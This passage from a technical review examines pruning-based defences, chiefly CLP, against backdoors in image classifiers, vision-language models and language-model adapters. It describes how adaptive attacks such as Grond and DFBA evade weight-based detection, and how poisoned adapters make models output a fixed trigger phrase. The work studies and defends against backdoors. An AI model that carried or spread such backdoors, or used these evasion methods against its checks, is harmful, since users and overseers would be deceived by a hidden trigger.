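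One experiment comes closer to testing this directly. Xu and Koffas tried variants of their own attack that used a small picture of a car as the trigger and either "automobile" or "airplane" as the target class. If a trigger survives because it shares features with its target, the car should survive better with the automobile target. With correctly labelled poisoned images, the ASR after CLP was 70.66% for automobile and 93.50% for airplane, and CLP had lowered it by less than four points in both cases. The match between trigger and target therefore made no obvious difference to CLP's effect, although other parts of the attack may also have helped these variants survive.

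Adap-Blend needs another explanation, since its trigger is a cartoon picture blended into the image. The attack varies its triggers and includes correctly labelled triggered images, which is meant to make triggered and ordinary images look alike inside the network. This plausibly also keeps any one channel from becoming too sensitive. Xu and Koffas didn't vary these features one at a time, so we don't know which defeats CLP.

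### Whether another threshold would help

The best threshold $u$ differs between networks, and Xu and Koffas report no search over it, so some of the failures could come from a poorly chosen threshold.

Because CLP prunes in a single pass, lowering the threshold $u$ removes the same channels plus more, and raising it removes a subset of them. On ImageNet200 with BadNets, the default setting lost 9.91 points of accuracy and left an ASR of 64.86%. Lowering $u$ enough to remove the backdoor would reduce accuracy further, and raising it would probably leave more of the backdoor intact. Probably no threshold would give both high accuracy and a low ASR on that network, because CLP ranks useful channels higher for removal than the ones that matter for the trigger.

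AdvDoor on GTSRB looks similar: accuracy drops by 5.71 points and the ASR is 66.39%. The argument is not a proof, because neither accuracy nor ASR has to change steadily as pruning removes channels.

On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced accuracy by only 0.39 points for Narcissus and 0.25 for Adap-Blend, which left plenty of room to lower the threshold. A lower threshold might have stopped these attacks, but nobody has published results across thresholds. The closest evidence is that Li and colleagues still measured a mean ASR of 21.41% after tuning CLP, which suggests that tuning doesn't solve the problem in general.

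### Backdoors spread over many channels

CLP misses a backdoor that is spread thinly over a layer, but this probably isn't why the common attacks survive. Pruning by the true trigger-activated change (TAC) worked for ten of the twelve attacks, and three of the twelve survived CLP, so TAC pruning worked on at least one attack that CLP missed. In that network, the trigger channels could be identified by how they reacted to the trigger, but CLP's weight-based score didn't find them.

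An attacker who controls the training and knows the pruning criterion can train the network to evade it, as Xu and Koffas designed their attack, Grond, to do. After CLP, Grond still had an ASR of 87.89% on CIFAR-10, 93.19% on GTSRB and 93.83% on ImageNet200. On ResNet-18, CLP could defend against the same trigger without the adapted training, so the training made the difference there. These results show that much of CLP's success depends on attackers not adapting to it.

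Knowing the trigger didn't help much against Grond either. Pruning the channels with the highest TAC lowered clean accuracy, which suggests the backdoor shares channels with ordinary classification. FT-SAM, the strongest defence against the twelve older attacks, left ASRs between 76.92% and 80.07% on CIFAR-10.

The attacker seems to need control of the training for this. Xu and Koffas also tried to hide the backdoor from CLP by changing only the training data. In their five attempts, the ASR was as high as 90.78% before pruning but never above 5.84% after it. A defender who has only a finished model and no images usually can't tell whether the attacker controlled the training or changed only the data.

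Xu and Koffas conjecture that fine-tuning defences tend to do better than pruning because they can adjust every channel, while pruning changes only a few. Their plots of weight changes in the last layers show that CLP changed a few channels in BadNets networks but failed to find such channels in Grond networks. The plots are consistent with the conjecture but don't show that this is the reason, because the fine-tuning defences also have clean images.

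### The disagreement over DFBA

DFBA writes its backdoor into an already trained network as a chain with one channel in each layer. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) say that several defences provably can't detect or remove it. They also report that it got past all six defences they tested, including "Lipschitz pruning". But Xu and Koffas measured an attack success rate of 9.57% after CLP.

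The proofs don't conflict with this measurement. They assume that none of the defender's images sets off the chain. Under that assumption, Cao and colleagues show three things:

- A detector that uses only the network's outputs on those images reaches the same verdict as it would for a clean network.
- So does a detector that uses only the gradient of the output with respect to the input.
- Fine-tuning on those images doesn't change the weights of the chain.

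None of the three results covers a defence that uses only the weights, as CLP does, so the claim that DFBA survives CLP rests only on an experiment.

Xu and Koffas ran four of the six defences against DFBA, and agree with Cao and colleagues only on I-BAU. I-BAU searches for changes to the input that mislead the network, then trains the network to resist them.

| Defence against DFBA (Xu and Koffas) | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
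|---|---|---|
| None | 88.99 | 100 |
| CLP | 88.96 | 9.57 |
| Fine-pruning | 86.85 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 86.68 | 10.10 |
| I-BAU | 85.48 | 100 |

The fine-tuning row is the most surprising, because the third result implies that fine-tuning should not change the chain's weights. Either some clean images did activate the chain, or fine-tuning disabled the backdoor without changing those weights, for example by changing other parts of the network.

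There are good reasons to expect CLP to work on such a backdoor. The chain has to amplify a weak signal from layer to layer, and the channel score estimates amplification. The chain is also as concentrated as a backdoor can be, so CLP can stop the signal by finding and removing any one of its channels.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for clean images that don't set off the chain, the backdoored network gives the same output as the network without the chain. After CLP, accuracy fell by 0.03 points, or three images out of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, which is about what we would expect if CLP had cut the chain and done little else.

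The remaining 9.57% is harder to interpret. CLP, ANP and fine-tuning all ended between 9.5% and 10.1%, about what a clean network would score if the test wrongly included images of the target class. But that mistake can't easily explain the 0.03% after fine-pruning. The 9.57% might be a small remnant of the backdoor or a measurement artifact.

It is unclear why the two groups disagree, and Xu and Koffas don't comment on the conflict. Their DFBA network began with an accuracy of 88.99%, while their other eleven were between 92.74% and 95.23%. Cao and colleagues report losing less than 3% of accuracy to the attack, so the two groups may have modified rather different networks. How far a link stands out depends on how strongly the attacker's settings make it amplify and on the other channels in its layer, so a different setting or base network could move it across the threshold. Running both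 groups' code on the same network would settle the question.

### The accuracy that pruning costs

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, CLP lowered accuracy by 0.67 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 points on Tiny ImageNet. Xu and Koffas found drops two to four times as large.

| Dataset | Networks | CLP: mean loss (points) | CLP: largest loss | FT-SAM: mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 1.95 | 4.75 (AdvDoor) | 1.77 |
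| GTSRB | 8 | 2.91 | 8.55 (WaNet) | 3.90 |
| ImageNet200 | 8 | 2.71 | 9.91 (BadNets) | 1.07 |

The newer attacks explain only part of the larger loss in clean accuracy, because Xu and Koffas also reported a larger loss on the five attacks that both groups tested on CIFAR-10 (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the input-aware attack and the label-consistent attack). Their mean loss on these attacks was 2.86 points, compared with 0.66 for Zheng and colleagues.

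The largest drop in accuracy was for the BadNets network on ImageNet200, from 80.65% to 70.74%. I-BAU, which uses clean images, reduced the same network's accuracy to 70.28%, so this network may have been unusually fragile. On GTSRB, CLP reduced accuracy less than FT-SAM, but FT-SAM removed far more of the backdoors.

Even a defender who has clean images and measures accuracy before and after CLP can't tell from the change whether the backdoor is gone. On CIFAR-10, CLP removed the SSDT backdoor and lowered accuracy by 0.04 points. It failed completely on Adap-Blend, where accuracy fell by 0.25 points, and left half of the attack in place on BadNets, where accuracy fell by 4.14 points.

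### Networks that were never poisoned

All these losses were measured on backdoored networks, so they may include both the loss from removing channels that the backdoor shared with ordinary classification and the loss from pruning channels unrelated to the backdoor. A defender who can't tell whether a model is backdoored needs to know the second loss, because they will also run CLP on clean models. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Xu and Koffas ran CLP on a clean model.

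The networks where CLP failed are a rough substitute for clean ones. In five of the 28 networks, CLP changed the ASR by less than two points, so the channels it removed made almost no difference to the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by 0.39 points for Narcissus and 0.25 for Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, 1.61 for Narcissus on GTSRB, and 4.06 for WaNet and 2.82 for AdvDoor on ImageNet200. A clean network might lose a similar amount, though poisoned training could have changed which channels have high scores.

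In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) propose training a control twin for every backdoored network, with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, and applying the same defence to both. They call the twin's accuracy loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. In their main experiment they ran eight defences from BackdoorBench on BadNets and its twins, with eleven training runs. Seven of the defences reduced the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 points for fine-tuning and 5.70 for I-BAU. The eighth, anti-backdoor learning, which tries to unlearn suspicious training images, usually destroyed the twin.

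CLP is not one of the eight. The most similar of them are ANP and fine-pruning, which also remove channels. The twin lost 2.49 points under ANP when the experimenters chose the threshold by looking at the ASR on test images, which no defender can do. It lost 6.44 points when they used a rule that never sees the ASR. CLP could do similar damage because its user always chooses $u$ without seeing the ASR, although its limit on how many channels it can prune per layer should reduce the damage somewhat.

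The accuracy lost to fine-pruning depends heavily on the fine-tuning that follows the pruning. A never-poisoned network lost 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. CLP has no repair step, so any accuracy a clean network loses to pruning is not recovered. This loss would be easy to measure with BackdoorBench's version of CLP.

The usual baseline for accuracy loss, the backdoored network, is also too low. Before any defence, the BadNets networks were 2.06 points less accurate than their untampered twins, so a loss measured from that baseline understates how far the repaired model is from a clean one.

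For some attacks the baseline distorts comparisons between defences. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench trains its WaNet, Bpp and input-aware networks with a learning rate that never falls, which leaves them less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning then raises their accuracy, so the defence appears to improve them. When they swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets, the defences' effect on the twins' accuracy changed sign. Averaged over fine-tuning and two related defences, it went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78 for WaNet, and from a loss of 0.50 points to a gain of 2.08 for BadNets.

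If a network's original training stopped too early, fine-tuning can raise its clean accuracy by continuing that training. CLP does no training, so it can't get this gain. A table that compares CLP with a fine-tuning defence on such a network makes CLP's accuracy loss look larger than it is, because part of the gap comes from training the network should have had before the attack.

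## Networks without standard convolutions and batch normalisation

Zheng and colleagues designed the channel score for convolutions that read every incoming channel and are directly followed by batch normalisation. ResNet-18 fits this description, but many other networks don't. One can still compute the score for their channels, but it may no longer measure how strongly a channel amplifies a change in its input.

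### Shortcuts and pre-activation

In the last stage of ResNet-18, the first block's shortcut convolution and the second convolution of each of the two blocks add their outputs to the same 512 maps. Pruning a channel in one leaves the other two contributions in place, and CLP never scores their sum. Suppose the trigger makes each convolution raise map 7 by 3, which is too little to stand out in any one layer. If the values are positive, so that the ReLU between the blocks passes them on, the map rises by 9 in total.

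Pre-activation networks, such as the PreAct-ResNet18 that Lin and colleagues used, put batch normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. Inside a block, batch normalisation still comes right after the first convolution, so folding works as usual. The output of the second convolution is added directly to the shortcut, and the batch normalisation at the start of the next block normalises the whole sum.

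The second convolution therefore has no single gain. Its signal reaches the next block's convolutions after normalisation, but it also continues along the next shortcut unnormalised. The stored standard deviation is also that of the sum of the convolution's output and the shortcut. Suppose a trigger channel hardly reacts to clean images, so its output has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the shortcut's values on the same map have a standard deviation of 1. In ResNet-18, batch normalisation divides the convolution's output by 0.1 before the addition, which gives a gain of 10 if the learned scale is 1. In the pre-activation network, it divides the sum by about 1.005 if the two parts are independent, so the gain is about 1. With the same filter, the trigger channel's score is about ten times lower than in ResNet-18.

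This may be one reason why CLP did so much worse on PreAct-ResNet18 than on ResNet-18 in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. It is also easy to write a program that wrongly applies the gains of the batch normalisation before a convolution to the filter's outputs, when they actually scale its inputs. If the layer has as many input channels as output channels, the program would run without an error message and return wrong scores.

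### Fully connected and depthwise layers

In a fully connected layer, a channel has one row of weights, and its score is the length of that row. Three channels with the rows (0.6, 0.8, 0), (1.2, 0.5, 0) and (2, 3, 6) have scores of 1, 1.3 and 7, which are also the channels' exact norms.

Each filter in a depthwise convolution takes only one input channel, so the reshaped kernel has a single row. The score is again the length of one weight vector, but it no longer always equals the true norm. For example, a 3×3 depthwise filter with weights 2, 3 and 6 and zeros elsewhere has a score of 7, but it multiplies a constant input map by 11, so its true norm is 11. The gap can be wider in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with 7×7 depthwise filters, where the true norm can be up to seven times the score.

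Depthwise layers also break the cancellation that lets CLP ignore earlier layers, because each channel depends on one particular channel of the layer before.

| Depthwise channel | Its own norm | Norm of the channel it reads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

CLP would rate B twice as sensitive as A, although the path through A can amplify a change ten times as much as the path through B. Multiplying the two norms would correct the ranking using only the weights.

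Few measurements exist for such networks. CLP barely weakened the backdoor that Xu and Koffas planted in InceptionNeXt on CIFAR-10. InceptionNeXt uses depthwise convolutions, but it also differs from ResNet-18 in other ways, so they may not explain the result. MobileNetV2 uses them too, but I wouldn't rely on Phan and colleagues' CLP results for it, given the duplicated figures.

### VGG and SENet

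Zheng and colleagues tested CLP against BadNets on VGG and SENet models as well as ResNets. They describe the results as very good on every architecture but published them only as curves of accuracy and ASR against the threshold.

CLP's derivation fits VGG better than ResNet, because VGG has no shortcuts between layers. It fits SENet worse, because SENet rescales each channel by a factor that depends on the image. SENet averages each feature map to a single number and passes these averages through two small fully connected layers to get the factors, which lie between 0 and 1. Since they change with the image, a defender can't fold them into the weights as they would a batch normalisation gain.

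The multiplication also means that the output may not have a finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first channel is multiplied by the sigmoid of the second. Raising the second channel from 0 to 0.1 moves this factor from 0.5 to 0.525, which changes the output by 2.5 if the first channel has the value 100 and by 25 if it has the value 1,000. The ratio of output change to input change therefore grows without bound as the first channel increases.

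CLP still removed BadNets from SENet. It compares channels only within a layer, so it doesn't need a finite Lipschitz bound for the whole network. This result is encouraging for other architectures without such a bound, though BadNets is the easiest attack.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models, split their input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and represent each token as a list of numbers. Most use layer normalisation. For a token $z$, channel $k$ becomes

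$$\hat z_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{z_k-m(z)}{\sqrt{s^2(z)+\epsilon}}+\beta_k,$$

where $m(z)$ and $s^2(z)$ are the mean and variance of that token's own numbers. The network stores only $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$. It computes the rest anew for every token, so a defender without data has no standard deviation to read off.

With layer normalisation, the defender could still multiply a channel's weights by $|\gamma_k|$ where the normalisation comes directly after them. Layer normalisation divides all channels of a token by the same number, so leaving out the divisor doesn't change how the channels compare. But batch normalisation divides each channel by its own standard deviation, which can give a rarely active channel a large gain. Layer normalisation doesn't do this, so the defender loses these separate standard deviations.

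Layer normalisation has a finite but very large Lipschitz constant. When a token's activations are almost equal, their variance is close to zero, and the layer can magnify a tiny difference by up to $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ times the learned scale. For the common setting $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, that is about 316 times the learned scale.

### Attention

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token's vector by three weight matrices. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values.

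Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this standard form of self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs can be arbitrarily large. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020), they showed that the norm of the layer's Jacobian is unbounded, which they attribute to a variance that can grow without limit.

A case with three tokens, 0, 10 and −10, shows the mechanism. Each token's query, key and value equal the token itself. All products with the first token are zero, so it gives each token a weight of one third and its output is 0. If the first token rises to 0.01, the products become 0.0001, 0.1 and −0.1. The weights shift to 0.332, 0.367 and 0.301, and the output rises to about 0.67, 67 times the change in the token. For tokens 0, $M$ and $-M$, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token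 is $(2M^2+1)/3$ at this point, or 6,667 for $M=100$. The main term, $2M^2/3$, is the variance of the three tokens.

Zheng and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant by the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. No such product can bound a dot-product attention layer, because the layer's slope depends on the tokens. Kim and colleagues propose a distance-based form of attention that does have a finite Lipschitz constant, but a defender has to work with the model they received.

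Standard attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is enough in practice, because real inputs are always bounded. Layer normalisation just before the attention step also limits the norm of each token vector. But the available bounds grow with the number of tokens and the size of the input, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes, so the bound for a whole network would be far too large to be useful.

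A score for a single layer can still be informative, because a channel's change can be split into weight norm, incoming change and alignment whether or not the earlier layers have a finite Lipschitz constant. In a transformer's fully connected layers, every channel in a layer receives the same incoming change, so the norm of a channel's weight row is as informative as in an ordinary classifier.

In the attention matrices, whether a row looks like an outlier depends on an arbitrary choice of basis. Suppose the query matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), with lengths 3 and 1. If we rotate the queries and the keys by 45 degrees, every dot product stays the same, so the network computes the same function. But both rows of the query matrix now have length 2.24. Singular values don't change under such a rotation, so they are a better starting point for attention layers.

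### A vision transformer repaired with clean images

Yang, Xu and colleagues repaired a vision transformer in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, but they used clean images. They cite CLP without testing it. Their method first finds the target class by unlearning clean images. It then trains the network to score that class well below the best alternative on clean images from other classes. Finally, it prunes the last layer's inputs whose weights for the target class changed most. The pruning step works the same way on a transformer as on a ResNet because both end in a fully connected layer.

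On ImageNet images, the method lowered the transformer's ASR from 99.82% to 0.91% and its accuracy from 94.33% to 92.58%. Ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR at 93.09%, though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen a learning rate too low for it to succeed.

### CLP on vision-language models

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* contains the fullest test of CLP outside image classifiers. It covers two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each has an image encoder, a language model, and a small adapter that connects them. The attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, on 3,000 examples, usually with 10% of them poisoned. When the trigger appears in the image, the model's answer contains the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

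The researchers adapted CLP to the adapter's matrices by computing the length of each row and pruning rows whose length was more than one standard deviation above the layer's mean. At the usual threshold of $u=3$, CLP can remove at most a tenth of a layer, but at $u=1$ it can remove up to half. They tested six attacks, including TrojVLM and VLOOD, which target this kind of model, on 512 images each. They measured clean performance by accuracy on questions about images or by CIDEr, a caption score that measures overlap with human captions and can exceed 100.

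| Attack | LLaVA, captions: ASR before → after CLP (%) | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41 → 59.77 | 92.29 → 4.10 | 99.80 → 100.00 | 100.00 → 100.00 |
| Blended | 97.85 → 51.76 | 98.83 → 94.34 | 95.70 → 96.29 | 97.46 → 93.36 |
| WaNet | 98.63 → 26.17 | 95.70 → 19.34 | 99.80 → 99.22 | 96.78 → 94.73 |
| Sample-specific | 98.44 → 2.93 | 99.22 → 92.19 | 99.41 → 93.95 | 99.80 → 99.61 |
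| TrojVLM | 100.00 → 50.59 | 99.80 → 4.30 | 100.00 → 99.80 | 100.00 → 98.24 |
| VLOOD | 81.64 → 0.98 | 99.41 → 84.77 | 99.80 → 96.29 | 100.00 → 100.00 |
| **Mean ASR** | 96.0 → 32.0 | 97.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 97.6 | 99.0 → 97.7 |
| **Mean clean score** | 120.8 → 116.8 | 72.2 → 65.2 | 62.8 → 52.0 | 84.1 → 83.9 |

CLP got the ASR below 10% in four of the 24 cases, all on LLaVA, and it didn't do so on both tasks for any attack. On Qwen3-VL it barely affected the backdoor, but it cut the TrojVLM model's caption score from 79.20 to 38.53. The researchers were promoting a rival method and report only one threshold for CLP, so a better setting may exist. Even so, I doubt the threshold fully explains such a complete failure on Qwen3-VL.

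Their analysis of the weights suggests a deeper reason. The defender here has the public adapter and can subtract it from the suspicious one to see what fine-tuning changed. On LLaVA, the singular values of this change were nearly the same for backdoored and clean fine-tuning. Most of the strongest directions in the backdoored change were also within 30 degrees of those in the clean one, but one was consistently more than 70 degrees away.

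Row lengths are a poor way to find such a change. If a row of the public adapter has length 2 and the backdoor adds a change of length 0.2 at right angles to it, the new length is about 2.01. CLP would detect almost no difference, although the row now responds to an input direction it previously ignored.

OrthoPurify removes these unusual directions from the change. It finds them by comparing the change with the one produced by fine-tuning the public adapter on 64 clean examples for eight steps. It brought the ASR to 0% in all 24 cases. In the BadNets caption model, it removed three directions that made up 3.4% of the change's total energy (its sum of squares). Removing the three directions most similar to clean fine-tuning instead took out 15.4% of the energy but left an ASR of 83.79%, so a direction's energy did not indicate whether it carried the backdoor.

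After CLP, at least 93% of the energy along the backdoor's directions remained in the LLaVA weights. The researchers then fine-tuned the repaired models on poisoned examples, and 50 were enough to restore a high ASR after CLP or fine-pruning. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify.

### Spectral tests on language models

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses singular values to detect backdoors in language models, but doesn't repair the models. It examines low-rank adapters, which people often download from public repositories. These small add-ons change a large frozen model by adding the product of two thin matrices to some of its weights.

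For each attention head in each layer, Z-PEFT computes the singular values of the adapter's changes to the query and value matrices, and of the sum of the two. It summarises each set in 16 numbers, including the eight largest values, the largest value's share of the total, and the stable rank (the sum of the squared values divided by the largest squared value). For singular values of 4, 1 and 1, the largest value's share is 0.67 and the stable rank is 1.125. For 2, 2 and 2, the share is 0.33 and the stable rank is 3.

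The method never runs the language model, but it does require training. Pitzalis and colleagues fit a linear classifier to these numbers, using a library of adapters labelled clean or backdoored. They measure its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Test on adapters for Llama-2-7B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New adapters of kinds seen in training | 0.999 |
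| An attack missing from training (mean of four attacks on one dataset) | 0.943 |
| The Alpaca attack, missing from training | 0.635 |
| AdaLoRA, an adapter type missing from training | 0.263 |

The last figure is worse than guessing, because the classifier tended to rank clean AdaLoRA adapters above backdoored ones. The most informative statistics also varied between attacks, so a defender without labelled examples has no single rule to apply, such as "the largest singular value is suspicious". Pitzalis and colleagues didn't test an attacker who shapes the adapter to look clean.

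These results seem to contradict the finding that backdoored and clean fine-tuning leave nearly the same singular values, but that study compared only overall spectra for the small module between LLaVA's image encoder and language model. These results come from a trained classifier that takes thousands of numbers from separate attention heads and can pick up differences too small to see in a plot.

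A defender who only needs to know whether an adapter is backdoored may not need to repair it, since they can discard a suspicious adapter and keep the base model. CLP was designed for image classifiers, where discarding the whole model is a much greater loss.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also needs no labelled examples, because his statistic uses only the weights of a fine-tuned language model. Its top-ranked candidate in the whole vocabulary is one of the words or word fragments in the trigger phrase. This doesn't remove the backdoor, but it gives the defender part of the trigger, which is needed to measure the trigger-activated change. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by excluding the layers it scans from the backdoor training and filling them with other changes. Against this attacker, the statistic found the trigger in none of 16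 models. In the eight where the filling was random noise of a matching size, the backdoor still worked every time.
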